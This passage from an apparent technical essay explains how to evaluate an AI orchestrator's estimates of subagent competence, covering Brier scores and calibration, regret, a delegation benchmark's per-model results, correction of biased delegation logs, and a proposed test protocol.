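One group should receive a neutral sentence with no success rate. Without this control, the researchers could mistake the effect of any added text for the effect of the estimate. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning to test whether confidence or doubt changed how often they handed a question to a tool. In one case, a neutral sentence lowered the handoff rate by 31.4 percentage points, more than the confident sentence did.

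Two further variations would test these mechanisms. The researchers could use jobs with one, three and five steps to see whether the same false belief does more harm in longer jobs. They could also give the false rate to a subagent that delegates further, while the orchestrator at the top receives only that subagent's past record. If the orchestrator can see the results of earlier jobs, the experiment would also show how long a false belief lasts. People may be slow to correct one, since *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy only about half as much as the evidence justified.

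## How to test whether competence estimates are good

A developer can test how well an orchestrator estimates competence by checking whether its probabilities are accurate, whether it makes good choices, or whether its finished jobs turn out well. These checks can rank orchestrators differently, so relying on only one may favour the wrong orchestrator.

Weather forecasters faced the same problem. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) reported the objection that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguished between how well a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, how well it matches what happens, and how much it benefits its users.

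### Accurate probabilities

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the estimates and the outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_t − y_t)²

Here p_t is the estimate for subtask t, and y_t is 1 if the candidate succeeded and 0 if it failed. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always estimates 0.5 scores 0.25.

Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Put all subtasks with the same estimate P_k into a group of size n_k. Let s_k be the group's success rate and s the overall success rate. Then

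B = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty, where

- calibration error = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − s_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(s_k − s)²
- uncertainty = s(1 − s)

Resolution measures discrimination, because it grows as the groups' success rates move apart. Uncertainty depends only on the subtasks.

The first section compared two estimators on 100 subtasks, of which 80 succeed. The first always estimates 0.8 and scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16. The second estimates 0.6 for every success and 0.3 for every failure, and scores 0.146 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.146. The totals are close, but the separate terms show that the first estimator lacks only discrimination and the second lacks only calibration.

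*Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured the resolution and calibration of language models' self-ratings. The models' confidence ratings had reasonable resolution but high calibration error. Their effort ratings did best on both measures, so a delegator might learn more by asking about effort.

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is easier to interpret. It sorts the estimates into bins, takes the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighted by the number of subtasks in each bin. An ECE of 0.10 means the stated probabilities are off by about ten percentage points on average. ECE does not measure discrimination, so the constant estimator gets a perfect 0. Small samples also inflate it. With ten subtasks in a bin, a perfectly calibrated estimate of 0.7 will differ from the observed rate by about 0.11 on average.

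A single run can make a correct estimate look wrong. If a candidate solves a task half the time, 0.5 is the right estimate, but its Brier score (squared error) is 0.25 on every run. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each estimate with the model's success rate μ over many runs of the same question. It proves that this removes the part of the expected Brier score due to luck, which is μ(1 − μ).

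They also measured how misleading one run can be by predicting Qwen3-8B's chance of solving each of 500 mathematics problems within 16 attempts. Treating one recorded result as the model's true ability gave a mean squared error of 0.125, compared with 0.027 for a simple classifier trained to predict success rates from the model's internal state.

### Good choices

*Regret* measures the quality of a delegator's choice as the expected value of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. Testers should calculate both values from success rates over repeated runs, because comparing the choice with whichever candidate happened to succeed would count bad luck as a mistake.

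Suppose a correct result is worth 10, delegating costs 1, and the orchestrator earns 6 on average by doing a subtask itself, so the threshold is again 0.70. The candidate has a 0.9 chance of success on 60 easy subtasks and a 0.5 chance on 40 hard ones. Two orchestrators make these estimates:

| | Orchestrator A | Orchestrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for easy subtasks | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Estimate for hard subtasks | 0.72 | 0.34 |
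| ECE | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Total earned | 640 | 720 |
| Regret per subtask | 0.8 | 0 |

Orchestrator A has better calibration and a better Brier score than orchestrator B, and both rank the subtasks in the same order. But A's estimate for hard subtasks is just above the threshold, so A delegates all 100 subtasks. B's estimates are further from the truth but fall on the correct side of the threshold, so B makes the best choice every time.

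Higher stakes reverse the result. If a failure also destroys 30 units of value, the threshold rises to 0.85. A now delegates only the easy subtasks, which is the best policy, while B delegates nothing and loses 2 units on each easy subtask.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a similar example in which rain forecasts have an ECE of 0.2, but someone using them to decide whether to take an umbrella loses nothing from the miscalibration. Hu and Wu propose measuring the most that someone could lose from miscalibration in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This worst-case loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so for an ECE of 0.2 it is between 0.04 and 0.4.

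There is still a good argument for calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that a decision maker can safely take perfectly calibrated predictions at face value for any decision. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter router for an agent deciding when to hand over its work.

This argument is strongest when an orchestrator's stakes vary from job to job. But calibration isn't enough, as the constant estimator shows.

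### Good final results

Better delegation choices may not produce better finished work. In *DecisionBench*, orchestrators with access to profiles sent a larger share of their delegations to the top-ranked peer, but quality hardly changed. Conversely, an orchestrator with poor estimates may do well if it can check the results easily and reliably.

An orchestrator's final results also depend on how well it writes instructions and combines the answers, so they don't show whether its competence estimates were the problem. Results also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that testers typically need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-percentage-point difference in success rate, and 36 to detect a one-point difference.

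### A benchmark with an exact best choice

On real jobs, testers can rarely tell what the best choice would have been. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a program can calculate the best choice exactly. The scenarios cover 23 kinds of collaboration, including resolving conflicting advice and replacing a partner. In each one, a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check the work, help a partner or take over.

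The prompt states how reliable each partner might be, how that could change, and what every action costs. The program works through every possible sequence of actions and results. At each point, the best action is the one with the lowest

expected cost now + expected cost of the best decisions afterwards.

In one scenario, the model has to complete a small job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a large job of type X. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being good and is otherwise bad. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. Failures on the three jobs cost 4, 8 and 12. Instead of using the partner, the model can pay for a backup that always works, which costs 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 for the three jobs. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, making it equally likely to be good or bad.

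If the partner succeeds at the first job, the chance that it is good at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875, but the possibility of an update lowers this to 0.725. Its chance of completing the last job is then 0.735, so delegating that job has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the cost of the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 5.88, so the model should pay for the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect either decision.

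This scenario also shows how to calculate the *value of information*, which is how much seeing a result improves later decisions. Without seeing the partner do the first job, the model should use the backup for the last one, at a cost of 3.5. If it sees that result, the last job costs 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27 on average. The information is therefore worth 0.23, so the model should decline a test that provides it at a cost of 0.30.

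### What the seven models did

The table shows how often each model made the best choice in all three decisions. Regret is the extra expected cost of the model's choices, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions available. "Needless tests" covers 32 scenarios in which the model could buy a test before starting but shouldn't. "Learning choices" covers 15 scenarios in which the best first action cost slightly more but revealed something useful about a partner.

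| Model | All three optimal | Regret | Needless tests (of 32) | Learning choices (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0.22 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 3.72 | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 1.19 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 2.96 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 6.68 | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 7.99 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 5.19 | 14 | 3 |

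DeepSeek was perfect in fewer scenarios than Gemini but had about a third of Gemini's regret. DeepSeek's regret may be understated, because at least 41 of its 77 errors were answers that the scoring program couldn't read, and these may not count towards regret.

The models usually reacted to evidence in the right direction. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in one respect, such as whether the partner had passed a quality check. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek correctly changed or kept their choice in all 36 pairs, but both of Sonnet's choices were optimal in only 31. In one pair, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a passed check and to choose a contract that pays for performance after a failed one. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after the pass and a still more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure.

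The models also bought tests too readily. In one scenario, a team could pay 0.30 to test a source, which would reduce its expected later costs by only 0.046. Every model except Sol bought the test. Across the 32 scenarios, the models bought 108 needless tests, including 61 for which no result would have led to a better decision.

Some of the same models passed up information they could have gained from ordinary work. In one scenario, using two advisers' routes had a slightly lower immediate expected cost than using only one (1.837 versus 1.860). But using only one would show whether that adviser was reliable, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku chose both routes. Across seven kinds of work that also had a version with a paid audit, Sonnet bought the audit whenever it was worthwhile but never divided the work in the more informative way. A test that counted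 only how often Sonnet checked its partners would not have detected this problem.

### Giving the models the right probabilities

Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios, adding the correct probabilities for each partner's reliability to every prompt. If poor estimates had caused the bad choices, this should have corrected most of those choices.

The probabilities helped less than that. In 396 comparisons where the model had seen the same history and gave a readable answer both times, they corrected 18 wrong choices but introduced 10 new errors. Haiku corrected six mistakes and made five new ones. Qwen chose optimally throughout 20 scenarios instead of 12, but much of this gain came from giving more readable answers.

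Most choices were already right, so there was little room for improvement. But the result suggests that an orchestrator can have accurate probabilities and still choose badly. Ordinary code could apply the rule instead, as with exploration scores.

The benchmark is a weaker test of how well models form estimates, because its prompts specify how often good and bad partners succeed, whether skill at one job carries over to another, and how likely a partner is to change. A real delegator has to infer all of this. Sol's result therefore shows that it can make excellent decisions when it is given this information. Each model also attempted each scenario only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

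### Results that the delegator never sees

A delegator has no logged results for the candidates it didn't choose, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial.

The missing results can make the worse candidate look better. Suppose an orchestrator has 500 easy and 500 hard subtasks. It gives 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones to a cheap candidate, and the rest to a strong one:

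| | Cheap candidate | Strong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy subtasks | 90% | 96% |
| Success on hard subtasks | 40% | 70% |
| Success if given all 1,000 | 65% | 83% |
| Easy and hard subtasks received | 450 and 50 | 50 and 450 |
| Success rate in the log | 85% | 73% |

The strong candidate is better at both kinds of subtask, but it is 12 points behind in the log because it received most of the hard subtasks.

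One remedy is to assign a small share of subtasks at random. If the orchestrator flips a coin for 100 of the 1,000, each candidate gets about 50 with the same mix of difficulty. The cheap candidate should succeed on about 65% of them and the strong one on about 83%. The standard error of the difference is about nine points, so the test will usually correct the ranking but won't measure the gap precisely. The orchestrator can limit the harm from failures by randomising only subtasks whose failures it can undo, but the results may not apply to riskier work.

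The other remedy is the kind of weighting that TokenRhythm uses to train its router, which multiplies each result by one divided by the probability of that choice. The cheap candidate succeeded on 405 easy subtasks, each of which it had a 0.9 chance of receiving, and on 20 hard ones, each with a 0.1 chance. Its corrected success rate is

(405/0.9 + 20/0.1) / 1,000 = (450 + 200) / 1,000 = 65%.

This weighting uses the existing log, but the log must record the probability of each choice and everything that influenced it. If the orchestrator never gives hard subtasks to the cheap candidate, weighting can't recover the missing results. Rare choices also make the estimate unstable. For example, if the cheap candidate had succeeded on 24 of its hard subtasks instead of 20, its corrected rate would have risen by four points.

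*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) reduces this instability by starting from a prediction r for every subtask. If the orchestrator chose the candidate, with probability q, and the result was y, the method replaces r with

r + (y − r)/q.

On subtasks that went to another candidate, the method keeps its prediction, r. The average is correct if either the predictions or the probabilities of choosing each candidate are accurate.

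Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, measured how much such corrections can matter. They built a log from questions that 13 models had all answered, keeping only one model's result per question and making correct results more likely to be kept. With cost ignored, a router trained on this log without correction scored 66.9. Routers with various corrections scored between 83.3 and 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's results. The benefit may differ in practice because a real router couldn't know in advance which models would answer correctly.

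### A test protocol

A good test would combine these methods. The testers would collect several hundred subtasks whose results a program can check. Before each decision, they would ask the orchestrator how likely each candidate, including itself, is to succeed. They would also run some subtasks without this question to see whether asking changes what the orchestrator does.

Evaluators could then apply the decision rule to the orchestrator's stated estimates and compare the result with its actual choice. If the orchestrator estimates a candidate's chance of success at 0.60 but delegates when the threshold is 0.70, better estimates alone may not improve its decisions.

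The testers would run every candidate and the orchestrator several times on a random sample of the subtasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) finds that comparing agents reliably on long, specialised tasks takes about five runs of each configuration. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also uses five runs, and excludes those that failed for outside reasons, such as exhausted credit. Running four candidates and the orchestrator five times each on 50 subtasks would take 1,250 runs. This would cost $1,500 at $1.20 per run, the price implied by the earlier figure for SWE-Bench Verified. Assigning the remaining subtasks at random would add evidence at little extra cost.

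Five runs give only a rough success rate for any one subtask, with a standard error of up to 0.22. This noise inflates the squared error of an estimate, but testers can correct for it on average by subtracting m(1 − m)/(K − 1) from the squared error, where m is the observed success rate and K is the number of runs. For three successes in five runs, they would subtract 0.06.

Repeating runs also leaves less money for new subtasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses how the variety of tasks and a limited budget together affect a benchmark's conclusions. Suppose success rates average 0.6 across subtasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the testers can afford 1,000 runs. Running 1,000 subtasks once each measures the average with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while running 200 subtasks five times each gives a standard error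 of 2.4 points. Repeated runs are therefore best kept for the sample used to score individual estimates and choices.

The subtasks should include kinds missing from the orchestrator's records. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models trained to judge hypotheses kept their calibration in new fields but lost their discrimination. Testing an orchestrator only on familiar work could miss the same weakness. In some subtasks, every candidate should be worse than the orchestrator, since *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that agents rarely turned down a weaker specialist. Halfway through the test, the testers could replace one candidate with a newer version under the same name and count how many results the orchestrator needs before its estimates fit the new version.

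The developer would repeat the test with different information about the candidates. The orchestrator would see only names in one group of runs, past records in another, and measured success rates for each kind of subtask in a third. In a fourth group, it would see rates with a known error, as in the experiment on false beliefs proposed earlier. If correct rates improve the orchestrator's choices, its own estimates were part of the problem. Otherwise, the developer should look at how the orchestrator uses the rates.

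For each group, the testers would report the Brier score with its split, the regret at low and high stakes, the final success rate, and the total cost. They should compare these results with those of two other orchestrators, one that does everything itself and one that uses a table of average success rates for each task type. Siegert recommends a similarly demanding comparison for weather forecasts, because a weak reference makes a forecast look more valuable than it is. If the orchestrator being tested doesn't beat the one that uses the table, its developer should switch to the table.
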